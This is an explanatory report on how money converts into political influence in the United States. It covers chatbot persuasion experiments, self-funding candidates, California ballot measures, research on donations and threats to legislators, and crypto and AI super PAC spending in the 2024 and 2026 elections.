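Unlike a television advertisement, a chatbot can answer a voter's particular objections. In experiments published in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to chatbots that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier elections. A 4-point shift usually doesn't change a person's vote, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study, so the effect may not be the same in a real campaign.

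Another 2025 paper, by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, reports two survey experiments with 10,417 people in which chatbots persuaded about as well as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, including the cost of getting people to pay attention. At the chatbot prices, 6,000 switches would cost between $290,000 and $440,000. The television prices in the table are higher than $100, probably in part because people watch an advertisement more attentively in a survey than at home.

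Chen and colleagues also judged that ordinary campaigning was much easier to scale up, because few voters will choose to have a long political conversation with a campaign's chatbot. AI systems have since become more persuasive, and by 2026 they were beating expert human persuaders in text conversations. That makes it easier to change the minds of people who talk to a chatbot, but it does not get more people to talk to one. Chatbots may help more by making persuasion last longer. In a study of British adults led by Kobi Hackenburg, more than a third of the effect of a conversation about a political issue remained a month later, whereas the effect of the Texas advertisements had faded within two weeks. If effects on votes also lasted longer, donors could usefully spend earlier.

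AI companies have the cheapest audience to reach, because people already use their chatbots. A company could reach these users at almost no cost by slanting its chatbot's answers, but it would risk losing customers if they found out.

### Candidates who pay for their own campaigns

US law caps hard money from donors but lets candidates spend as much of their own money as they like. Michael Bloomberg, the founder of a financial-data company and a former mayor of New York, spent about $1 billion on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries. He entered in late November 2019, and by mid-February advertising had raised his support in national polls from low single figures to about 15%. He then performed badly in a televised debate, won only the territory of American Samoa on the main day of voting, and withdrew the next morning. He received about 2.5 million votes and spent roughly $400 for each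 one.

David Trone, who co-founded a chain of wine shops, spent more than $60 million of his own money on Maryland's 2024 Democratic Senate primary and lost by about 10 points. But J.B. Pritzker, an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune, spent about $170 million and won the 2018 race for governor of Illinois. That year Rick Scott, then governor of Florida, spent more than $60 million of his own money on a Senate race and won by about 10,000 votes out of more than 8 million.

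Money most plausibly decided the result in Scott's case, because the race was so close that almost anything that helped him could have made the difference. Pritzker won by almost 16 points in a good year for Democrats and might have won with far less spending. Defeats like Bloomberg's do not show that advertising failed, because candidates often fund their own campaigns when they lack the supporters and endorsements that attract donations. The cases suggest that a fortune can make an unknown candidate known within months, after which voters judge the candidate.

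### Ballot measures: voting on a law directly

In some US states, citizens can put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting signatures. This is a company's shortest route from spending to policy, because no legislator has to vote for the law. Ballot measures also carry no party label, and persuasion has worked better in experiments on them. Across 23 results, mostly from mail and canvassing, Kalla and Broockman find an average gain of 3.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 5.0.

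The most expensive examples come from California. A state law that took effect in January 2020 could have required Uber, Lyft and DoorDash to treat their drivers as employees. They and other delivery companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that exempted them, while its opponents, mainly unions, spent about $20 million. The measure passed in November 2020 with almost 59% of the vote, about a year after the companies filed it, so the conversion lag was little more than a year.

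Money is sometimes less effective for the side that wants a change. In 2022 Lyft and its allies spent millions supporting Proposition 30, a proposed tax on incomes above $2 million to pay for electric cars and other climate programmes, but voters rejected it (CalMatters, 2022). This time Lyft faced rich opponents and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom.

The largest fight came in November 2026 over Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of California's billionaires. A healthcare workers' union proposed the tax to replace federal health funding. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to The Santa Clara's *California Voters Reject Prop. 40 Billionaire Tax* (2026). Very rich opponents gave $378.4 million to defeat it, while the campaign in favour raised $33.5 million. Sergey Brin, whose fortune comes from Google, gave $102 million.

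The opponents also used their money to drain the union's. According to *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* (Kiernan, 2026), they paid for rival measures that conflicted with the tax, which forced the union to spend most of its funds early, on signatures. *Controversial Billionaire Tax Will Appear on November Ballot in California* (Mehta, 2026) reported that the union had spent $31 million on signatures by June. That left it perhaps $2.5 million to answer many advertisements claiming that the tax was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts.

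It is harder to say whether the money decided the result. The measure had been popular earlier in the year, and moving 2.8% of voters from yes to no would account for the whole margin of defeat. That shift is smaller than the average effect in the ballot-measure experiments. But the political scientist Martin Gilens told Fortune (2026) in June that support for ballot measures often falls as an election approaches. *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* (Walters, 2026) reports that only 141 of the 410 measures that have reached the state's ballot since 1911 have become law. Newsom and the state teachers' union also opposed the tax. The same voters approved a separate tax on high incomes, according to *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026), so they may have distrusted a tax on assets in particular,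 with or without the advertisements.

If about 11 million people voted, as in the 2022 midterms, 2.8% of them is about 310,000. If the opponents' money moved exactly that many, they paid about $1,200 per switched vote, close to the high end of the television prices for a House seat. The price was still low for billionaires, because the union expected the tax to raise about $100 billion and the campaign against it cost less than 0.4% of that. Raising the chance of defeating the tax by even half a percentage point would have made the campaign worth the money.

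The donors saw the union's measure defeated and one of their own two rival measures pass. That measure, Proposition 42, bans new state taxes on personal property, including wealth, and won by about 2.6 points. The other rival measure failed, although many of the same people had paid for it. The union has said it will try again in 2028 if the legislature does not find the money for healthcare, but Proposition 42 is now an obstacle.

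## What donations and threats get from legislators

The United States has no federal ballot measures, so a donor who wants a federal law needs votes in Congress. The simplest approach is to give money to sitting members. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why people gave so little if this worked. American campaigns then cost about $200 million, while the subsidies, contracts and rules that donors were supposedly buying were worth hundreds of billions.

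The sugar industry's political donations were small compared with the subsidies they may have protected. The industry gave $192,000 in 1985, the year of a House vote on sugar subsidies, according to Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* The subsidies survived by 267 votes to 146, but the economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that without the donations they would have lost by 203 to 210. The subsidies transferred about $1.1 billion a year from consumers to the industry, or more than $5 billion over five years. If Stratmann was right, the industry gained at least $26,000 for each dollar it donated.

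No ordinary investment pays anything like that. If donations did, sugar companies should have given far more, and other industries should have copied them. They could legally have given more. Companies and unions give to candidates through political action committees (PACs), which collect voluntary gifts from managers or members and pass on capped sums. In the 2000 election the average PAC gift was $1,700, against a cap of $10,000, and 40% of the Fortune 500 companies had no PAC. So either donations buy much less than the sugar figures imply, or money influences legislators in ways that donation totals do not show.

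### Whether donations change votes

Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 studies of how donations affect votes in Congress. Three in four estimates showed no statistically significant effect, or an effect in the wrong direction. They also tested the House from 1978 to 1994, using ratings from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber picks 12 to 20 bills in each Congress and scores members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. Among members of the same party with similar districts, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most 2 points higher. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30 points.

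Even the 2 points disappeared when they compared each legislator's votes across terms. Suppose one member gets $100,000 a term from companies and votes with the Chamber 90% of the time, while another gets $20,000 and votes with it 40% of the time. The money could explain the difference, but the first member may already favor business, and companies may donate for that reason. Comparing members with themselves is a better test because it separates the effect of donations from a member's existing views. Across the House, members did not vote with the Chamber more often in terms when companies gave them more.

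This test can miss some kinds of influence. A legislator who stays loyal because of the same donation every year will show no change in money or votes, and so will look unaffected. A score averaged over a dozen or more bills can also hide a single bought vote.

The survey still suggests that donations may sometimes affect votes. If they never did, chance alone would produce a significant effect in the expected direction in about one test in 40, but the surveyed studies found such an effect in roughly a quarter of their tests. Some of those results must come from donors giving to legislators who already agreed with them, but perhaps not all. Roscoe and Jenkins (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Campaign Contributions' Impact on Roll Call Voting*, pooled more than 350 tests and concluded that donations affected about a third of the votes.

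Sugar again provides the best evidence that donations can change votes. In June 2013 an amendment to cut back the sugar programme failed in the House by only 206 to 221. The industry then raised its donations to sitting members by more than 50% after inflation, and in May 2018 a similar amendment lost by 137 to 278. Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian compared each district's two votes in *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2023). In the 93 districts whose vote changed, they estimate that the chance of a vote for reform was about 75% with no sugar money and about 20% with $15,500. The result held among the 53 individual members who switched sides between the two votes.

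The 2013 reform amendment needed eight more votes to pass. If $15,500 lowers a wavering member's chance of supporting reform by 55 percentage points, the industry could expect to turn eight votes against reform for only about $225,000.

Comparing each member with themselves controls for any lasting sympathy for sugar growers, but not for a change of mind. If some members began to support the industry for other reasons and the industry noticed, it may have donated because of their votes. Sugar also had almost no opposition. The three largest US candy companies gave House members $152,900 in 2018, while the sugar industry gave $5.2 million, and the programme costs each consumer only about $10 a year. An AI company might face similarly weak opposition on a technical clause that nobody else is watching, but this is less likely on copyright or safety testing, where organised opponents, including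 other AI companies, would pay to resist.

Donors could also save money by paying for only the last few votes a bill needs. *Vote Buying in the US Congress* examines two decades of House votes and links narrowly passed bills to well-timed donations. A ZEW Mannheim summary of research on the same question reports that in election years, donations rise around the dates of votes on contested bills. But party leaders also work hardest to win the last few votes, so a run of narrow victories alone doesn't show that donors paid for them.

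### Why people give anyway

If donations rarely change votes, donors need another reason to give. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most giving is consumption, meaning that people donate because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as they give to charity. In the 2000 election, about 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each, too little for anyone to expect a favour. Even 94 top executives at 12 large companies gave only about 0.05% of their pay, close to the share of national income spent on campaigns. Spending on races for governor rose with people's incomes but did not depend on the size of the state's budget once incomes were taken into account.

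Small donors weaken the influence of large ones, because a legislator who can raise money from thousands of supporters has little need for any one industry's PAC. Candidates in close House races relied more on individual donors than candidates in safe seats did.

At least some rich donors give as if they expect something back. *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior* (Teso, 2025) tracked the donations of 401,557 corporate leaders from 1999 to 2018. When a member of Congress joined a committee that dealt with a leader's industry, that leader's donations to the member rose by 11%. Someone who gave purely for enjoyment would have no reason to give more because a member joined a particular committee.

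The 2003 conclusion also predates super PACs. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) report that after *Citizens United*, one of the 2010 court rulings that led to super PACs, the share of donations from the top 1% of donors tripled and legislators' votes moved closer to what wealthy people wanted, especially on taxes and spending. The shift was larger among legislators who relied more on those donors. To check that the money was a cause, Babenko and colleagues used donors' deaths, which cut off donations for reasons unrelated to a legislator's views. Small donors may therefore protect legislators less than they did in 2000.

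### What recorded votes leave out

Most of what a company wants from Congress never comes to a recorded vote. A committee chair can kill a bill on AI safety testing by never scheduling it. A change to one definition can exempt most of the companies the bill was meant to cover, and the final vote will not show the change. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* argues that access is valuable because it lets a group influence a bill while staff draft it and a committee amends it.

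Researchers have linked money to these earlier stages, though mostly through correlations. *Access Scarcity, Legislative Generalization, and the Business-Oriented Shift of the Congressional Agenda* reports that members who take on more business issues receive more money from business PACs. Parmigiani, in *Campaign contributions and legislative behavior*, finds that members funded by a smaller group of donors sponsor fewer bills and make fewer speeches, and that the gap in bills is wider on health and social welfare. Large donors may prefer legislators who leave existing policy unchanged, or inactive legislators may attract few small donors.

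Donation records don't show all of a donor's influence. Marco Battaglini and colleagues found that after one of a candidate's top donors died, the candidate was less likely to win later elections and, if elected, voted more with the party and worked on fewer policy areas. The size of the donor's own gifts did not explain these effects, which seem to come from the donor's friends and fundraising contacts. A newly rich AI founder may need years to build such contacts, even though they can match the gifts immediately.

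### Getting a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a randomised experiment that provides much firmer evidence on access. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 House offices to ask them to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. The offices belonged to every representative of one party who had not yet sponsored the bill. In each district the group had found about a dozen members who had given money to political campaigns. It told 64 offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were "local campaign donors" and the other 127 that they were "local constituents". The emails were otherwise the same.

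| Most senior person the office offered | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, down to legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were hardly more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. Only eight donor groups and three constituent groups met the member of Congress or the chief of staff, so the true ratio could be well above or below five to one, though chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that wide. The result is less certain when only meetings with members of Congress are counted.

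Kalla and Broockman could not tell why the word "donors" worked. Staff may have hoped for a donation, or thought that donors knew or cared more about the bill. The emails did not include the amounts or recipients of the visitors' donations. In a separate brief, Kalla and Broockman point out that the visitors were ordinary people without famous names or super PACs, and that large donors probably get access more easily.

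The experiment does not show whether the meetings changed policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it. But for a donor who wants only a hearing, the last step from money to access took weeks at most, because the researchers gave each office three weeks to reply.

### How a threat can work without being carried out

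Money may also influence legislators who never receive any of it. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) offers this as a solution to Tullock's puzzle. In its model, an interest group threatens to fund a candidate's opponent if the candidate refuses a favour. Granting the favour loses the candidate votes because voters dislike it, but refusing also loses votes because the opponent can then afford more advertising.

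Let T be the sum the group would give the opponent after a refusal, G the sum it gives the candidate for agreeing, and O anything it gives the opponent in any case. A candidate who cares only about winning will grant any favour that costs fewer votes than this sum would buy:

T + G − O

Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens each candidate with a $10,000 gift to the other. The stronger candidate will grant a favour worth $12,000 in votes (10,000 + 2,000). The weaker one will grant a favour worth $8,000 (10,000 − 2,000), despite receiving nothing. The group has obtained $20,000 worth of support for $2,000, and the donation records would show only the $2,000.

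An interest group can use the same reserve to threaten every legislator at once. In the 1998 election, the sugar industry's 17 PACs had $800,000 left over. If each of the 435 House winners feared that the industry would spend all of it on their opponent, the threats would add up to $348 million. Under the legal caps, the eleven PACs with enough money to give an opponent the $10,000 maximum could threaten to spend $110,000 per race, or $48 million across the House. That is still 40 times what the sugar PACs gave to House candidates.

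Chamon and Kaplan used House elections from 1984 to 1990 to test two predictions about groups that rely on threats. Such a group should never fund both sides of a race, because the two gifts would cancel out, and it should give mainly to candidates who are sure to win, because their support is worth the most. Both patterns appear in the data. Even in the closest races, only about 7% of the money from groups that gave to both parties went to both sides of the same contest. But a group that only wanted meetings with future members of Congress would also give to likely winners and avoid funding their opponents, so these patterns do not prove that legislators were responding to threats.

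Direct evidence of threats is rare because few donors put them in writing. The tobacco industry's PACs split their money almost evenly between the parties in 1990. After Democrats backed anti-tobacco laws and lawsuits, the Democratic share fell to 21% by 1998, while their total giving rose almost fourfold. This looks like punishment, although the companies may simply have moved their money to the friendlier party.

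A super PAC can make much larger threats because it has no spending cap. Suppose one threatens to spend $10 million against each of 50 legislators if they support an AI bill. The threats total $500 million. If 48 back down and two defy it, it has to spend only $20 million, or about $417,000 for each legislator who backed down.

The low price depends on few legislators defying the fund. The table shows what happens to a fund that has only $100 million.

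| Legislators who defy it | Cost of spending $10 million against each | What the fund can afford to spend against each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 million | $10 million |
| 10 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 25 | $250 million | $4 million |
| 50 | $500 million | $2 million |

All 50 legislators would be much safer if they acted together, but each would rather let others go first. Party leaders can help by promising money to members who come under attack, or by putting the measure into a large bill that everyone has to support. A fund backed by an AI fortune would be harder to exhaust. One per cent of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, about $1 billion, would be twice the amount needed to carry out all 50 threats.

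### When legislators believe a threat

A threat can succeed even if advertising moves few votes. For example, if a $10 million attack would lower a legislator's chance of re-election by 5 percentage points, and the legislator sees a one-in-five chance of being targeted, then defying the fund lowers the chance of re-election by 1 point on average. That risk is small, but there may be no electoral gain to offset it, because few voters will reward a legislator for opposing an obscure clause. A legislator with no firm view on the bill therefore has an easy reason to drop it, though one who cares strongly about it may accept the risk.

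Legislators are more likely to take a fund's threats seriously if it already has the money, which they can see because super PACs have to disclose their balances. Legislators also need to know which votes will bring an attack, because they have no reason to obey a fund that attacks members who did what it wanted. Most of all, the fund needs a record of carrying out its threats, such as the one that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, built in 2024. A fund may rationally spend $10 million on a race it expects to lose, because sparing one opponent would make the others less afraid.

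That requirement adds to the conversion lag. A new fund can announce itself within weeks, but it can't show that it is serious until the next primary or general election. After that election, a legislator may change position in a day without the fund spending anything more.

Threats are weakest against members in safe seats, where even $10 million would not elect the other party's candidate, so the fund has to find a plausible primary challenger. Members who plan to retire have no reelection to lose. A rival fund can also promise to match any attack, and since the effect of advertising depends on how much one side outspends the other, a believable promise cancels much of the threat. If the fund publicly fails to defeat a member, its threats become weaker still, because other legislators see that a candidate can survive the spending.

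### Why donors do better when voters are not paying attention

A legislator weighing a donor's threat also has to consider what voters will do. If an issue is salient, meaning that voters care about it when they choose a candidate, siding with the donor against them could lose the legislator more votes than the donor's attack would. But the legislator loses almost no votes by siding with the donor on an issue that few voters follow.

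The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made the best-known case that businesses tend to win on issues voters pay little attention to. His 2011 book, *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, examines the rules for hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Voters rarely think about these rules, and organised managers usually got the ones they wanted. Culpepper credits the managers' lobbying and legislators' deference to them, rather than campaign donations. Companies may therefore win on obscure issues without giving money, so not every such win should be credited to donors.

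Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, studied 666 House votes between 2005 and 2018 to test whether donors gain from public inattention. Representatives were more likely to vote against their constituents' preferred position if they had received more money from groups that opposed it. The link was significantly stronger when events such as natural disasters drew attention away from politics. Such disasters do not change which legislators a donor likes, so donations to legislators who already agree with the donor cannot easily explain the difference. This is good evidence that public attention limits what donors get, and that the limit can weaken while the news is focused on other events.

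Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, applied the idea to AI in a 2025 thread, after investors and technology companies had announced more than $100 million for super PACs that favour the industry. Eth argued that when an issue rarely changes votes but matters a great deal to rich donors, a politician's safest course is to please the donors. The donors can attack an opponent over issues voters do care about, such as immigration, inflation or healthcare, without having to persuade anyone about AI. Party leaders have the same incentive, because they want the donors' money for close races, and they can keep a bill from reaching a vote. A few legislators willing to defy the donors would therefore not be enough to pass a law. Eth expected the industry to gain something close to a veto over federal AI legislation.

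A skeptical reader on the forum LessWrong raised Tullock's puzzle again, asking why other industries had not spent $100 million if it could buy so much influence. This may be partly because a super PAC benefits every company in its industry, including those that do not contribute, so each has a reason to let others pay. A few very rich companies can overcome that problem more easily than thousands of small ones, which would help AI companies as long as they agree on what they want.

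Another reader argued that if many industries have $100 million and few gain much by spending it, the scarce resource must be political skill or connections. Fairshake's success would then owe more to its staff than to its budget. Eth had already noted that some of the same people would work on the new AI super PAC. In a later reply, a commenter judged the AI group less skilful than Fairshake had been, and was less worried as a result. If skill is what matters, an AI company cannot gain influence faster just by spending more.

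Someone asked how strong the evidence was that spending had caused the cryptocurrency industry's rise. Nobody in the discussion gave a figure for what a super PAC must spend to win a legislator's vote. Eth relied partly on reports of what politicians were asking their consultants, which are hard to check.

One reader thought that no amount of money could keep legislators from regulating AI once it became frightening enough. This is the most important objection for the future. Eth had called AI a low-salience issue "at least for now", and public concern has risen since. An AI company that tries to block a law by threatening legislators needs at least one election to make the threat credible, and by then voters may care enough about AI to make it worthwhile for legislators to defy the company.

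## Crypto and AI super PACs in the elections of 2024 and 2026

The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, raised $260 million for the 2024 elections, according to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. AIPAC, a pro-Israel group that had been the strongest single-issue force in congressional elections, raised $87 million that year, and the real-estate group that usually ranks next raised $20 million. Most of Fairshake's money came from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested billions in crypto.

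Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent modest sums on dozens of candidates who were almost sure to win and very large sums against a few critics. AI investors copied the method for 2026. The two industries' spending is the best test so far of whether new technology money can buy influence in Congress.

### Fairshake's targets in 2024

The first target was Katie Porter, a California congresswoman and critic of crypto who was running for the Senate. Fairshake spent $10 million on attack advertisements before the primary on 5 March 2024. They accused Porter of mistreating her staff, the kind of charge that focus groups had found most damaging. None mentioned crypto, which few voters cared about. Porter came third with about 15% of the vote, and only the top two candidates advanced to the general election in November.

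Fairshake's spending almost certainly did not decide that race. Porter finished more than a million votes behind the Republican in second place, Steve Garvey. If Fairshake's advertisements had taken all of those votes from Porter, it would have paid less than $10 per vote, far below any price that researchers have measured in American elections. Adam Schiff, the Democrat who came first, had also spent millions on advertisements that raised Garvey's profile among Republicans. Politicians still took Porter's defeat as a warning. Alexander quotes a political operative who called the choice of target "a masterpiece" because it let the industry frighten anyone even slightly critical of it.

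In the general election, Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost by about 206,000 votes. If Fairshake's money had switched 103,000 voters, half that margin, each would have cost about $390, which is near the low end of the cost per vote of television advertising in a House race. But the two sides together spent more than $400 million in Ohio, and Donald Trump carried the state by 11 points. Brown did much better there than the Democratic presidential candidate. Fairshake still claimed credit for his defeat, saying that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". The quotation appears in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), an analysis by Molly White, who tracks technology companies' election spending.

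Money is more likely to have changed the result in Michigan, where Fairshake spent about $10 million supporting Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat who won a Senate seat by about 19,000 votes. Switching 9,500 voters would account for that margin and would have cost about $1,050 per voter, well within the range for television advertising.

### How long the stablecoin law took

Crypto companies got their first major federal law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It sets rules for stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Companies can issue them if they hold matching reserves.

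| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | A House committee approves an earlier stablecoin bill |
| December 2023 | Fairshake announces itself, with about $78 million |
| 5 March 2024 | Porter loses |
| 22 May 2024 | The House passes a broader crypto bill, with 71 Democrats in favour |
| 5 November 2024 | Brown loses, and Trump wins the presidency |
| 4 February 2025 | Senators introduce the GENIUS Act |
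| 8 May 2025 | Democrats block the bill in the Senate |
| 17 June 2025 | The Senate passes it by 68 to 30 |
| 17 July 2025 | The House passes it by 308 to 122 |
| 18 July 2025 | Trump signs it |

The law was enacted 19 months after Fairshake's announcement, 16 months after Porter's defeat, and about eight months after the general election. Any of these intervals can be read as the time it took to convert money into policy only if the money caused the law.

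If Fairshake's spending mattered, it did so by changing how legislators behaved rather than who sat in the Senate. The bill got eight more votes than the 60 it needed to overcome a filibuster, so no single seat decided it. The Ohio race didn't decide who ran the Banking Committee either, because Republicans won 53 of the 100 seats and would still have taken the chair with 52. Slotkin voted for the bill, but the Republican she beat was also friendly to crypto.

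There are signs that Fairshake's spending influenced Democratic senators. Eighteen of them voted for the bill even though Elizabeth Warren, the most senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, fought it. Republicans needed at least seven Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster. Fairshake had supported some of the eighteen, and the others knew what it had spent against Brown. But its influence had limits, because Democrats blocked the bill in May and some supported it only after winning changes to the text.

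Other factors also pushed Congress to favor the crypto industry. Trump, who had once said that Bitcoin seemed like a scam, campaigned as a friend of the industry in 2024, and in 2025 his family's crypto company launched a stablecoin. The House committee had approved its bill before Fairshake announced its formation. Few voters had a view on stablecoins, so legislators risked little by pleasing the industry. Crypto money may have contributed to Trump's change of mind, in which case his support and the industry's money are not entirely separate explanations.

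Most likely, Trump's victory made some stablecoin law probable, and Fairshake made it easier to find the Democratic votes needed to pass one. If so, the money brought forward a law that was already coming, perhaps by a year or two, and 19 months is the lag for an easy case. The industry's policy agenda was still incomplete in March 2026, by which time it had moved at least $288 million towards the midterms, according to White's *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*.

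### Two AI networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. By April 2026 the network reported raising more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

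It has one arm for each party. The Democratic arm, Think Big, promoted a Utah candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while the Republican arm, American Mission, promoted a Texas candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai (2026) includes both promotions among more than 300 online advertising campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement for Gober that did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination.

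In late 2025, on the day Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, announced a run for Congress, Alexander wrote that Andreessen's method had "basically worked" in 2024 and would probably work again. Bores was an obvious target because he had written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety bill. Alexander believed that Leading the Future had $200 million, about twice its actual starting sum. He allowed that someone might stop it, since American campaigns are cheap enough for one or two rival billionaires to do so. He added that a thousand people giving $7,000 each could provide $7 million in hard money, which candidates value more than a super PAC's help.

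Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, and planned to spend $50 million to $100 million. Daniel Eth had predicted a near-veto for the industry, but after the news he argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the new network could compete with the industry despite having less money.

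Eth's main reason was diminishing returns. The first advertisements in a primary make a candidate known, and later ones repeat the message to people who have already heard it. Donors also fund the most valuable races first, so the second $50 million buys less than the first. Leading the Future would have to divide its money among more causes, such as data centres and energy supply. Once both sides are well funded, a politician can support regulation, which voters favour in almost every poll, and still have financial backing. Eth supports regulation and had reason to welcome the new group, but none of these arguments depends on that.

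Anthropic, the network's best-known donor, gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4), in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Most observers expected the first gift to pay for election advertising until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company had forbidden it. When announcing the second gift, Anthropic (2026) applied the ban to both gifts and to federal, state and local races.

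The condition may restrict the network less than it seems. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It can spend Anthropic's money on staff and public education, which leaves more of its other donors' money for elections. In the second quarter it gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC that backed Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

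Meta, which owns Facebook, separately promised tens of millions of dollars to a California committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. The totals for Congress do not include spending on state politics.

According to reports filed by early November, AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, including primaries. Crypto super PACs had spent about $170 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts AI donors' gifts to super PACs and nonprofits at over $180 million. These gifts exceeded the AI super PACs' spending partly because Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left after the election, and partly because some of the money, including Anthropic's $40 million, went to nonprofits for purposes other than electing candidates.

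### Where the 2026 money went

The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Other counts for that race are higher. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) counts $27 million, including spending by other groups that favour safety rules.

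Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. The seat is so Democratic that the primary decides it. Leading the Future had beaten its chief target, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and told both camps on election night, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". White had argued before the vote, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that one junior member would have little effect on AI law and that both sides mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. That message was mixed, because writing an AI safety bill can bring $8 million in attacks but also $15 million in support, and a candidate with similar views can win.

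After the primaries, the AI networks spent little on contested seats as public hostility to AI grew. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The competitive race it spent the most on was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican Darline Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline".

The table shows the largest contests and a few smaller ones. The results come mainly from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

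| 2026 race | Industry | Spending | Did that side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | Crypto | $64 million against Brown and for Jon Husted | No |
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | AI, against regulation | $8.1 million against Bores | Yes, but the winner also favours AI safety rules |
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | AI, for regulation | About $15 million for Bores | No |
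| Nebraska Senate | Crypto | $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Yes |
| Illinois Senate, Democratic primary | Crypto | $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton | No |
| South Carolina Senate | AI, against regulation | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Graham | No |
| Wisconsin 1st district | Crypto | $1.9 million for Bryan Steil and against his opponent | No |
| Colorado 8th district | AI, for regulation | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Yes |

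Brown's return was the crypto industry's worst defeat. The industry spent more to keep him out in 2026 than it had on any other race, including its 2024 campaign to remove him. Steil's loss also hurt the industry because he chaired the House subcommittee that handles digital assets.

### Why win rates mislead

After the election a Fairshake spokesman claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's side won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Coin tosses would produce at least 10 wins in 18 about 40% of the time. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million backing losers.

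A group can raise its win rate by giving small amounts to candidates who are already likely to win. The 91% win rate that Fairshake claimed for 2024 is suspect for this reason. That year Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates, and forecasters gave 82% of them at least a 75% chance of winning before voting began.

The problem is even clearer with the AI networks, because two with opposite aims both rarely lost. By July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to a CNBC article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

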